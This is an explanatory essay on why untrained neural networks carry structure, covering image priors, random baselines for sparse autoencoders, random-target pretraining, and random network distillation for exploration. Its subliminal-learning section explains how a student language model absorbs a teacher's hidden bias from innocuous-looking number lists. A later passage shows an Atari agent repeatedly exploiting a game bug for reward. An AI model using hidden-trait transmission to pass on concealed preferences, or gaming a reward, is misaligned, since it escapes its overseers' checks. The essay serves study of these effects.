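Some property other than this bias could still explain why trained networks generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues therefore varied the bias in their 2025 paper *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*. They used networks with ten layers of *tanh* units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, and drew the starting weights from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. Raising σ from 1 to 8 pushed the networks into a chaotic regime and weakened their bias towards simple functions. In ReLU networks, larger starting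 weights hardly changed the bias.

They then trained the tanh networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the test half. The networks with σ = 1 made far fewer errors than those with σ = 8 when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex, which is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems.

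The networks with σ = 8 did much worse, even though the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely overall. With a slightly weaker bias, such as 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 100 would together be 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as those of complexity 0. Among the functions that fit the training data, the complex ones then have more total probability than the simple ones.

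### The architecture sets the level of complexity

A network's *architecture* is its arrangement of layers, units and connections, as opposed to the values of its weights. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) compared many architectures by giving them random weights and evaluating them on a grid of two-dimensional inputs, so that each network's outputs formed a greyscale picture. The paper measured how well each picture compressed and how much of it came from high-frequency waves or high-order polynomials, and these measures largely agreed.

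ReLU networks produced smooth pictures at every depth and weight size. Extra layers and larger weights made the pictures much more complex in networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian units, and so did multiplying internal signals together. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept the complexity low. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within a layer to a standard mean and spread, removed the effect of weight size. The number of units per layer had no effect.

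Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias towards low frequencies. In this network, random weights set the strengths of waves of every frequency, and its pictures looked like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they found it practically useless. They saw similar effects of architecture in language models. An untrained GPT-2 produced fairly repetitive sequences when started from one random token (a word or piece of a word). Switching its units to ReLU made the sequences simpler, and switching them to tanh or sine made them more complex.

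A bias towards simplicity can also do harm. On a modular arithmetic task where the correct answer changes quickly with the inputs, ReLU networks learned the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions succeeded after the researchers adjusted the scale of their signals. In another experiment, both a handwritten digit and a band of colour predicted the label, and networks biased towards low complexity relied on the colour.

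Simplicity is therefore not a property of all neural networks. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU units, residual connections and layer normalisation became popular because researchers were collectively searching for architectures that work on real data. If so, an untrained network's architecture contains some information about the world, even though its weights are independent of it, because people chose the architecture after seeing what worked.

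### Repairing an image with an untrained network

*Convolutional networks*, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, are a striking example of how much an architecture can contribute. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, used them to repair damaged images without training them on any other images. The procedure is as follows:

1. Fill an input array z with random noise, and keep it fixed.
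2. Give a convolutional network random weights θ. The standard version had about two million.
3. Compare the network's output, f_θ(z), with the damaged image x₀, and use gradient descent on θ to reduce the squared error ‖f_θ(z) − x₀‖².
4. Stop after a limited number of steps, usually a couple of thousand, and use the network's output as the repaired image.

If the image has missing pixels, the procedure measures error only on the known pixels, and the network fills in the missing ones. To enlarge a small image, the procedure shrinks the network's large output before comparing it with the small image.

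Stopping early matters because the network has enough weights to reproduce almost any image, including any damage in it. Ulyanov and colleagues fitted the network to a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, a version with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The error fell much faster for the original and noisy photographs than for the shuffled pixels or pure noise. On an image with compression artefacts, the output after 2,400 steps showed most of the picture without the artefacts, but by 50,000 steps the artefacts had returned.

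They scored the repairs by *peak signal-to-noise ratio*, measured in decibels, where a gain of 10 means the squared error is ten times smaller. Their nine noisy test images would have started at about 20. A single run raised the score to 29.2, and averaging over the last steps and two runs raised it to 31.0. CBM3D, an established hand-designed method, scored 31.4. When they enlarged small images fourfold, the untrained network scored 29.9 on one standard test set, compared with 28.4 for ordinary interpolation and 32.1 for a network trained on a large collection of images. With half the pixels missing, it beat a method based on convolutional sparse coding on all eleven test images, by between 0.3 and 6.5 decibels. They did not expect it to fill in a missing part of a face, because that requires knowing what faces look like.

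Later theory partly explains why noise takes longer to fit. While the weights stay close to their starting values, the output changes almost linearly with them, and gradient descent removes the error in each pattern of pixels at its own rate. The network fits smooth patterns fastest because neighbouring pixels share most of their calculation. Reinhard Heckel and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi proved in *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2020) that early stopping therefore removes noise for a simple two-layer network.

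Another approach is to use a deep decoder, a network with fewer weights than the image has pixels. It cannot fit the noise, so there is no need to stop training early. *Algorithmic guarantees for Inverse Imaging with Untrained Network Priors* (Jagatap and Hegde, 2019) studies how to recover an image from a small number of random weighted sums of its pixels. It proves that a random Gaussian matrix approximately preserves the lengths of images that a two-layer decoder can produce, much as in the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. The number of sums needed grows with the number of weights but only with the logarithm of the number of pixels. The paper's algorithm alternates between adjusting the image to match the sums and refitting the network to the image. It converges to the true image if the matrix preserves lengths in this way.

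The proof assumes that the network can produce the true image and that each refit finds the best weights. It doesn't explain why real photographs should be close to what the network can produce. *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (Scarlett, Heckel and colleagues, 2022), a survey of this theory, describes untrained networks as broad models of natural images, whereas a trained network can specialise in, say, brain scans.

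### Random baselines in interpretability

If untrained networks contain this much structure, finding structure in a trained network doesn't show that training put it there. This is a problem for *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside networks. One common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rebuild another model's internal signals from a large set of units called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to a concept. To check, they have a language model describe a latent from examples of text that activate it, then test how well the description predicts which other text activates it.

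In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. The description scores for trained and random models were often similar, and for the largest model they overlapped. The gap was wider for small models.

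The random models represented a token by the same random vector every time it occurred, which preserved the regularities of the text. A control destroyed those regularities by giving each occurrence a fresh random vector as input, and the scores fell almost to chance. This is the same difference as between a random reward function and a noise reward.

A short calculation shows how these regularities could survive random layers. Suppose an input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are features and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the features from D to WD but leaves the sparse list z unchanged. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks made their outputs easier to describe sparsely, even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

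One of their measures, the entropy of a latent's activity across different tokens, did separate trained models from random ones. This entropy is low when the latent responds to a single token. In the trained models it rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents there were more abstract. In the random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

Commenters in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, gave much the same explanation for why random and trained models score similarly. A latent that responds to one token is the easiest kind to describe, so a random model can score well with only such latents. One commenter blamed the evaluation methods and expected random models' features to be much worse. Another said that Anthropic had run sparse autoencoders on a random one-layer model in 2023 and found many single-token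 features, but that the rest made little sense. These commenters were defending sparse autoencoders more than the scores, and Heap and colleagues also say that autoencoders may capture more from trained models than the average scores show.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model, Gemma-2-2B, and made part of the autoencoder random. An autoencoder's *encoder* determines which latents are active, and its *decoder* gives each latent a direction in the model's internal signals. They report that their random baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but the closest matches come from a version whose decoder could still learn, as long as each direction kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. That limit is loose, because a direction can meet it and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a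 feature perpendicular to its starting point, while two random directions in Gemma-2-2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

This partly restricted version reproduced 79% of the variation in the model's signals, compared with 85% for full training, 60% with a frozen encoder, and 58% with a completely frozen decoder. Another test measured whether changing latents could edit one fact without disturbing others. Full training scored about 0.72 to 0.74, the partly restricted version up to 0.78, and the frozen versions around 0.6.

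Good reconstruction does not guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right features either. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial signals from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tried reproduced about 71% of the variation but found only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of benchmarks, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures.

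The completely frozen versions did best on *sparse probing*, which selects the single latent that best identifies a concept, such as the topic of a news story. In one comparison, a frozen decoder and full training both scored 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The autoencoders had 73,728 latents, so some were likely to match almost any concept by chance, and the test used labelled examples to pick them out. Much of the information about the concept could therefore have come from the labels.

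## Can a network learn useful features by predicting a random target?

An untrained network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so its outputs can serve as labels. Transcribing speech or sorting photographs by hand is expensive, but a random function can label any amount of data without human work. A network that learns to predict these labels may develop features that help with a real task, even though the labels themselves mean nothing.

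### Predicting a code for something hidden

Suppose a recording has a missing stretch X, and C is the part around it that can still be heard. A programmer draws a random function h without looking at any recordings, keeps it fixed, and trains a network to predict the code h(X) from C. Because h(X) depends only on X, the chain rule for mutual information gives

I(X;C) = I(h(X);C) + I(X;C | h(X)).

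The last term cannot be negative, so I(h(X);C) ≤ I(X;C), which is the *data processing inequality*. Turning X into a code can lose information about the context but cannot add any. A network that uses the context to predict the codes of new recordings must therefore have learned some relationship between the context and the missing sound.

For example, suppose the missing sound is a, e, s or t with equal probability, and the context shows only whether it is a vowel or a consonant. The context then gives one bit of information about the sound. Suppose also that the code permanently assigns each sound a 0 or a 1 by coin flip. Of the 16 possible codes, two separate the vowels from the consonants and keep the whole bit, eight keep 0.31 bits and six keep nothing, for an average of 0.28 bits. Two such codes used together keep 0.57 bits on average. With 8,192 possible labels, the four sounds almost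 always get different labels, which keeps the whole bit.

The inequality gives only an upper bound. The network may fail to find the link, or may find a useless one. For example, a constant hum from the microphone would also help it predict the missing stretch.

### Random codes for speech

In *Self-Supervised Learning with Random-Projection Quantizer for Speech Recognition*, Chiu, Qin and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a method called BEST-RQ. It describes every 10 milliseconds of sound by 80 numbers, which measure the energy in different frequency bands. A random matrix reduces four consecutive sets, or 320 numbers, to 16. The method then finds the vector closest in direction to the result in a *codebook* of 8,192 random vectors, and uses that vector's position in the codebook as the label. The matrix and the codebook never change.

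Next, BEST-RQ replaces 400-millisecond stretches of the recording with noise, hiding about a third of it, and trains a network to predict the labels of the hidden parts. After this *pre-training*, the network trains on transcribed speech in the usual way.

The standard measure is the *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. On the harder test set of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, BEST-RQ and w2v-BERT, a method of the same size that learns its targets, both scored 2.9%. Among models that transcribe speech as it arrives, BEST-RQ scored 6.6%, w2v-BERT scored 6.9%, and a model of the same size without pre-training scored 9.4%.

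Chiu and colleagues also found that the random codes were poor descriptions of speech. A small recogniser that received only these codes got 72.8% of words wrong, compared with 36.1% for codes from a network trained to compress and reconstruct speech. But as targets for pre-training, the random codes led to an error rate of 2.9% and the learned codes to 3.1%. A recogniser that receives only codes loses everything they leave out, whereas in pre-training the network receives the sound itself and the codes only determine what it learns to predict. The learned codes did better when there was little speech for pre-training, but this advantage disappeared as the amount grew.

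Some draws of the matrix and codebook work better than others. If most sounds map to a few codes, the labels are easier to predict but pre-training is less useful. A low prediction error is therefore weak evidence of good features, and *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance* (2025) argues that BEST-RQ's pre-training error is a poor predictor of later performance.

Using several codebooks makes the method less dependent on a single random draw and keeps more information, as with the two codes for vowels and consonants. In *Optimized Self-supervised Training with BEST-RQ for Speech Recognition*, Baumann, Wagner and colleagues (2025) combined six codebooks with an extra training loss and a grouping of recordings by sound. Together, these changes cut the error rate on the harder test set from 16.6% to 11.5% in their smaller set-up.

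Others have made the targets less random. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing BEST-RQ Pseudo-Label Quality through Online Refinement for Automatic Speech Recognition*, replaced the random matrix with the directions in which speech varies most, and moved each codebook vector to the centre of the sounds assigned to it. They also added a second codebook, shaped by the middle layers of the network in training. Their word error rates on the harder test set were:

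| Transcribed speech | No pre-training | Random codes | Refined codes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 hours | 14.7% | 10.1% | 8.8% |
| 10 hours | 39.2% | 12.6% | 11.2% |
| 1 hour | 93.0% | 16.9% | 14.8% |

Random codes alone provided 78% of the total improvement with 100 hours of transcribed speech and 97% with one hour. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of an average random draw, because Xu and colleagues used the best of five.

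*Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (iFlytek Spark Audio Team, 2026) describes the largest recent example, a model pre-trained on 13 million hours of audio. The training method keeps the random codebook but changes what it encodes. The random matrix receives the internal features of a speech recogniser already trained on about 1.5 million hours of transcribed speech. The labels look as arbitrary as BEST-RQ's, but they contain information from the transcripts.

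### Copying an untrained network

In BEST-RQ, the network has to predict targets for masked audio. Networks can also learn from a random target when much less of the input is hidden.

Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, made two altered copies of each photograph by randomly cropping, recolouring and blurring it. They gave one copy to a fixed, untrained network and trained a second network to predict the first network's output from the other copy. They tested each network's features with a *linear probe*, which freezes the network and trains only a weighted sum of its features to name the class of each image. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the probe's accuracy was 1.4% with the untrained network's features and 18.8% with those of the network trained to predict its output.

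Grill and colleagues call this result the core motivation for their method, BYOL. If predicting a bad network produces a better one, the better one can become the next target. In BYOL the target's weights slowly follow those of the learning network, and the probe's score rises to 74.3%.

The image alterations also contributed to this result. People chose alterations that leave the object in the photograph recognisable, so a network that learns to ignore them gets some information from people about what matters in the image.

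In *Random Teachers are Good Teachers*, Sarnthein, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) removed that hint. Their teacher was an untrained network. The student had the same architecture, received the same unaltered images and learned to match the teacher's outputs. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a linear probe scored 35.5% on the teacher, 39.0% on the raw pixels and 46.0% on the student. With another architecture, the probe scored 36.6% on the teacher and 52.0% on the student.

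Because the student computes its features from the pixels, the data processing inequality implies that the features cannot contain more information about the class than the pixels do. The linear probe measures only the information that a weighted sum of the features can pick out, and training increased how much it can pick out.

When Sarnthein and colleagues trained the student on random noise and then tested it on photographs, it did no better than the teacher. When they trained it on photographs instead, its score rose steadily as they increased the number of photographs from 500 to 5 million. Students trained on one collection of photographs also did well on others, so they had probably learned something about photographs in general.

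The student's starting point mattered too. Sarnthein and colleagues set its weights to

θ_S = [(1 − α)θ_T + αθ′]/√(α² + (1 − α)²),

where θ_T holds the teacher's weights, θ′ is a fresh random draw, and the denominator keeps the variance constant. Results were about equally good for α from 0 to 0.6. Above that, students learned more slowly and ended up with worse features, although even an independent student (α = 1) improved considerably on its teacher.

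In the main experiments α was about 10⁻¹⁰, so the student began as an almost perfect copy of the teacher. It could have reached zero error by closing that tiny gap, but it moved a considerable distance and settled on weights that matched the teacher less well and gave better features. Sarnthein and colleagues found that the error rises steeply on one side of the teacher's weights and gently on the other, with the better features on the gentle side. They don't know why this happens only near the teacher.

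### Labels with no connection to the images

An untrained teacher gives similar labels to similar images. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) studied the limiting case, in which each image gets a random class regardless of what it shows. The labels then have zero mutual information with the images, so a network can only memorise them.

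Even so, the first layer learns something about the images. Maennel and colleagues proved that the *principal components* of its weights, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most and least, line up with those of the images. The proof uses symmetry, assuming that the images follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and that the starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction. Flipping the sign of every image's component along one principal direction then leaves the distributions of images, labels and starting weights unchanged, so the distribution of trained weights must stay the same too. But the flip reverses the sign of any covariance between the weights along that direction and the weights along another, so that covariance must be zero.

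Real images aren't Gaussian, but Maennel and colleagues found close alignment on CIFAR10 too, with both random and real labels.

Training a network on random labels can speed up later training. In one experiment, a network trained on 20,000 images with random labels then learned a set of 25,000 different images faster than a network that started from scratch, whether the second set had real labels or random ones. Training tends to enlarge a network's weights, which can itself speed up later learning, so the weights were scaled back to their original size before the second stage.

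With different starting weights and a different number of random classes, the same procedure slowed later training. Maennel and colleagues traced this to the later layers, which specialise in the memorised labels. Many of their ReLU units then output zero for almost every new image and stop learning. In both cases, final accuracy on real labels was lower than without random labels, so the only benefit was speed.

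### Outputs that only look meaningless

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's traits from outputs that seem unrelated to those traits. In their simplest experiment, they trained a teacher network to recognize handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. Training used only the ten digit outputs, so the spare outputs changed only because they share the network's inner layers with the digit outputs.

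A student with the same starting weights then learned to match the three spare outputs on images of random noise. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student's ten digit outputs identified more than half of the test digits, compared with about 10% for guessing, even though its training included no digits or labels.

A short calculation shows why the shared start matters. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and suppose it is small. Let J hold the derivatives of the spare outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's spare outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference, with step size η, changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

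Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

So the student never moves against the direction of the teacher's training, whatever the input images are. If Δ was one small step of gradient descent on digits, then to a first approximation the student's step cannot make the student worse at digits, and will usually make it better. If the student has different starting weights, the gap between the outputs mostly reflects the difference between the two random sets of weights, and the guarantee no longer holds. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, measured 75.2% accuracy with shared starting weights and 9.5% with different ones.

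The calculation does not cover real training, which takes many steps. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the digit experiment 100 times and got an average accuracy of 55.3%. On 78% of steps, the direction that improved the match with the spare outputs also improved digit recognition, though its average cosine similarity with the direction for improving digit recognition was below 0.01. When they removed this small overlap at each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student still matched the spare outputs as well as before.

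Li and colleagues got better results with noise images than with real digits, but the student of a random teacher learned nothing useful from noise. A random teacher has learned nothing, so any useful structure must come from the images. In Li and colleagues' digit experiment, the teacher's weights already contain that structure, and the inputs only have to produce outputs that reflect it.

Language models show a similar effect. Li and colleagues instructed one to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on the numbers alone. The copy named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% for a copy trained on numbers from a model without the instruction.

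A student model can sometimes pick up a teacher's bias without sharing its starting weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned many small language models on numbers generated by teachers biased toward a particular animal. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any student in a control group, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, only 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

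Part of the signal was in how often the teacher used each number. The teacher's bias had changed some of these frequencies, although nobody reading the lists would have noticed. When Tang and colleagues replaced the lists with numbers drawn independently at the same frequencies, between 40% and 92% of the effect remained in one family of models.

We can therefore tell whether a target is uninformative only from how it was produced, not from how it looks. An untrained network's weights are independent of the digits because nobody used any digits to choose them. The spare outputs of a trained network look just as arbitrary, but they depend on everything that shaped its weights.

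The student and its training also affect how much of that information it picks up. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect in language models disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on called a low-rank adapter. They concluded that the adapter was responsible, but Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the effect can occur without one. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with only 3% when all the weights were trained. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also produced a strong preference for cats.

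## Why does error at copying a random network help an agent explore?

A network trained to copy a random target may learn good features, and its remaining errors are also useful because they tend to be larger on inputs unlike those it trained on. *Random network distillation*, or RND, rewards an agent for finding such inputs. Yuri Burda, Harrison Edwards and colleagues introduced it in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* for games in which ordinary trial and error makes no progress.

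The most famous of these is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level is a maze of 24 rooms with keys, doors and many ways to die. Rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play. An agent that acts at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million.

One remedy is to add an intrinsic reward for visiting rare states, such as 1/√n for a state the agent has visited n times. This works well when there are few enough states to keep a count for each one in a table. In a video game, though, nearly every screen differs from all the earlier ones by at least a few pixels, so almost every count would be zero or one. RND uses a prediction error instead of a count.

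### The procedure

1. Give a target network random weights and never change them. It turns each screen x into a list of k numbers, f(x).
2. Give a predictor network its own random weights. It turns the same screen into another list, g(x).
3. Whenever the agent reaches a screen, compute the squared error ‖g(x) − f(x)‖² and add it to the game's reward as a bonus.
4. Train the predictor to reduce this error on the screens the agent has seen, train the agent on the combined reward, and repeat.

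The bonus varies in size between games and shrinks during training, so Burda and colleagues divide it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its discounted sums. They also shift and rescale each pixel to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then clip the result to between -5 and 5. The target network's weights can't adapt to the input, so without this pixel normalization its outputs might hardly differ from one screen to the next.

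The agent learns one value function for the game's reward and another for the bonus, then adds them, so the two can treat "game over" differently. The value function for the bonus includes bonuses from later games, because otherwise the agent would avoid a risky jump towards an unexplored room. The one for the game's reward covers only the current game. If it included later games, the agent could collect an easy early reward, die on purpose and repeat.

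### What the error measures

A linear example shows where the information in the bonus comes from. Suppose the target has one output, f(x) = w·x, where the entries of w are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The predictor is v·x, and v starts at zero. Each gradient descent step adds a multiple of some training input to v, so v stays in the subspace S that the training inputs span. Once the predictor fits those inputs exactly, v is the projection of w onto S.

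Now split a new input x into a part inside S and a perpendicular part, x⊥. The predictor is right about the first part and contributes nothing for the second, so its error is w·x⊥. Averaged over all draws of the target, the squared error is

E[(w·x⊥)²] = ‖x⊥‖².

Suppose the agent has only seen the input (1, 0). Training makes v equal to (w₁, 0), so at the point (0.6, 0.8) the error is 0.8w₂ and the expected squared error is 0.64. The expected squared error is 0 at the familiar input (1, 0) and 1 at the perpendicular input (0, 1). Because these values average over the target's random weights, they depend only on how each input relates geometrically to the past data.

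A single draw can make a new point look familiar. If w₂ happens to be 0.1, the point (0.6, 0.8) scores only 0.0064. The target has many outputs to make this less likely. With k independent outputs, the average squared error typically differs from its expected value by a fraction √(2/k), or 10% for 200 outputs.

The target doesn't have to be random if the predictor's initial weights are. If the target is zero everywhere and the predictor starts at random weights v₀, the error is v₀·x⊥, and its expected square is still ‖x⊥‖². If the target and the predictor's initial weights are both random, the expected squared error doubles to 2‖x⊥‖². Burda and colleagues mention earlier work that used the error in predicting a constant zero as an exploration bonus.

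The error shows which inputs the agent has met, but not how the environment's dynamics connect them. The value the agent learns for the bonus does depend on these connections. For a fixed policy and a fixed list of bonuses b, this value is Ψb, where Ψ is the successor matrix from earlier. A familiar corridor that leads to unfamiliar rooms therefore has a high value, although its own bonus is low. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes RND similarly, as a fixed random function that supplies novelty and a value function that predicts how much novelty the agent will collect.

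Real networks aren't linear, so Burda and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on zeros and one other digit, keeping the total number of images constant. The zeros stood for states the agent had seen often, and the other digit for states it had seen rarely. The predictor's error on new images of the other digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose. The error therefore works as a rough count of visits to similar images, which an exact count of each image cannot provide.

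### RND and ensembles

An older way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to train an *ensemble*, several networks that start from different random weights and learn the same labelled data. The networks agree where the data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere, but training many of them takes a lot of compute. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, for infinitely wide networks, RND's error measures the same thing as an ensemble's disagreement.

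The wider a network is, the less each weight has to move during training, and in the limit the output changes linearly with the weights. A fixed function Θ(x, x′), the *neural tangent kernel*, then gives the effect that training on x′ has on the output at x. Let X be the training inputs and ε₀ the difference between predictor and target before training. After training, the difference at x is

ε(x) = ε₀(x) − Θ(x,X) Θ(X,X)⁻¹ ε₀(X).

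The last term is the part of the initial error that training on X removes.

Now take two members of an ensemble that trained on the same labels. When we subtract one from the other, the labels cancel, and their difference follows the same equation, with their own initial difference in place of ε₀. The predictor and target are also two random networks with the same architecture, so both initial differences have the same distribution. The error of RND is therefore distributed like the disagreement between two ensemble members. The difference between two independent members has twice the variance of one, which gives

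½ E[ε(x)²] = Var[f(x)],

where f(x) is now the output of one trained member. (One statement in the paper leaves out the ½, but the proof divides by 2.) The linear example gives the same result, since an ensemble of linear predictors has variance ‖x⊥‖² and RND with two random starts has an expected squared error of 2‖x⊥‖².

Zanger and colleagues also showed that half the average squared error over k outputs has the same distribution as the sample variance of k + 1 ensemble members. In this limit, a predictor and a target with 512 outputs each can therefore replace 513 separate networks for estimating ensemble variance.

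The proof assumes that the starting weights are independent and Gaussian, that gradient descent takes infinitely small steps on all the data at once until it converges, and that the dataset is fixed. An exploring agent violates the last assumption, because the bonus influences which data the agent collects next. In simulations with ten training points, the gap between RND and an ensemble shrank as the networks got wider, but those data were fixed too.

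### Results on Montezuma's Revenge

Burda and colleagues tested RND on six Atari games with sparse rewards. They added it to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared it with PPO alone and with a bonus for errors in predicting random features of the next screen. Most runs lasted 1.97 billion frames. The average final scores were:

| Game | PPO alone | Next-screen bonus | RND | Average human |
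| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" reports the first known method to beat the average human on Montezuma's Revenge without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Agents trained only on the exploration bonus, without the game score, still found more than half of the level's 24 rooms, and one run found 21. They also scored points, because they had to collect keys, which are worth points, to reach new rooms. In one long run trained on both the bonus and the score, the agent visited all 24 rooms and once completed the level, scoring 17,500.

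Once the agent had collected every reward it could get reliably, the bonus often kept it jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

RND rarely completed the level because of a key puzzle. The level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works once. The last room is behind two doors, so the agent has to save keys by leaving earlier doors shut, even though opening them would earn an immediate reward. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), completing the level takes at least three keys and visits to at least 15 rooms. Burda and colleagues concluded that RND handles short-term decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that require coordinated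 decisions over a long time.

Other methods have since done much better. HyperAI's leaderboard of published results, *Atari Games On Atari 2600 Montezumas Revenge*, lists RND at 8,152, Agent57 at 9,352, a method that also trains the target network at 21,565, and Go-Explore, which remembers promising places and returns to them before exploring further, at 43,791. These scores come from different amounts of training and different rules about what the agent may know. *TopoExplore* (2026) reports that Go-Explore solved the first level in 57.6 million frames, about 3% of a standard RND run, but that version of Go-Explore used information about the level, room, keys and position.

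A high score doesn't always indicate exploration, either. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), which uses a tree search to explore, reports a previously undocumented bug in the game. In one room, if an agent carrying a key jumps from a rope onto the skull's platform, it loses the key and gets a reward. The key in the first room later reappears, so the agent can repeat this forever without seeing anything new. The researchers had to detect the jump and discard the runs that used it.

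### The noisy television

Prediction errors have other causes besides novelty. The answer may be random, the predictor may lack the information or capacity to get it right, or training may fail. The best known of these problems is the *noisy-TV problem*, a thought experiment about agents that get a reward for failing to predict the next observation. Such an agent would watch a television showing static indefinitely, because static is never predictable. Tosses of a fair coin are also unpredictable. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error stays at 0.25 however many tosses the agent has seen.

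RND avoids this because the target network always gives the same output for the same picture. The predictor has to learn the target's output for a picture of heads and for a picture of tails, and the bonus disappears once it has learned both.

The next-screen agent in the table had this problem. The game was set to repeat the agent's previous action at random, so an agent on the boundary between two rooms couldn't predict which room it would be in next. It ended up moving back and forth between them.

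RND is only partly protected from noise. Its target is deterministic, but the observations may not be, and every frame of static is a new image. In the linear example, d frames from a screen with d pixels of independent noise would span all d directions, and the bonus would disappear. A nonlinear target could take much longer to learn. Another approach rewards the *improvement* in a prediction, which falls to zero if the agent can learn nothing more. Burda and colleagues considered such methods too computationally demanding to scale up, but *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reported one that made progress on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

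### A predictor that copies too well

If the predictor learned the target's own weights, it would match the target on every possible input, and the agent would never get a bonus again. Burda and colleagues argued that gradient descent does not find those weights in practice, citing the MNIST test.

That depends on the networks. In the linear example, a predictor trained on (1, 0) also has zero error at (100, 0), even though the two inputs are far apart. The blog post *How to Break Your Random Network Distillation* shows a similar failure in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. Both networks in the post use filters that cover three-by-three patches. There are only 2⁹ = 512 such patches, so a network that has learned the right output for each of them has nothing left to learn from a new scene.

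The same post describes two more failures. With starting weights close to zero, all the target's outputs were about 0.5, so the predictor could learn that one number and no scene produced a large error. A bug also redrew the target in every episode, which brought the bonus back for scenes the predictor had already learned. After fixing both, the author trained the predictor on a pattern that repeated every 30 steps. When a part was removed and the pattern fell apart, the bonus rose.

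*Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (2026) analyses this problem for wide networks. The error can vanish on unfamiliar inputs if the target varies too little in the ways the predictor finds hard to copy. Untrained networks tend to compute simple functions, so an ordinary target may well have this fault. The proposed remedy is to build the target from random features with an adjustable bandwidth, which sets how different an input must be to count as new. This improved both novelty detection and reinforcement learning performance. A bandwidth that makes the target vary too much is also a problem, because if every screen were given an unrelated number, every screen would look equally new.

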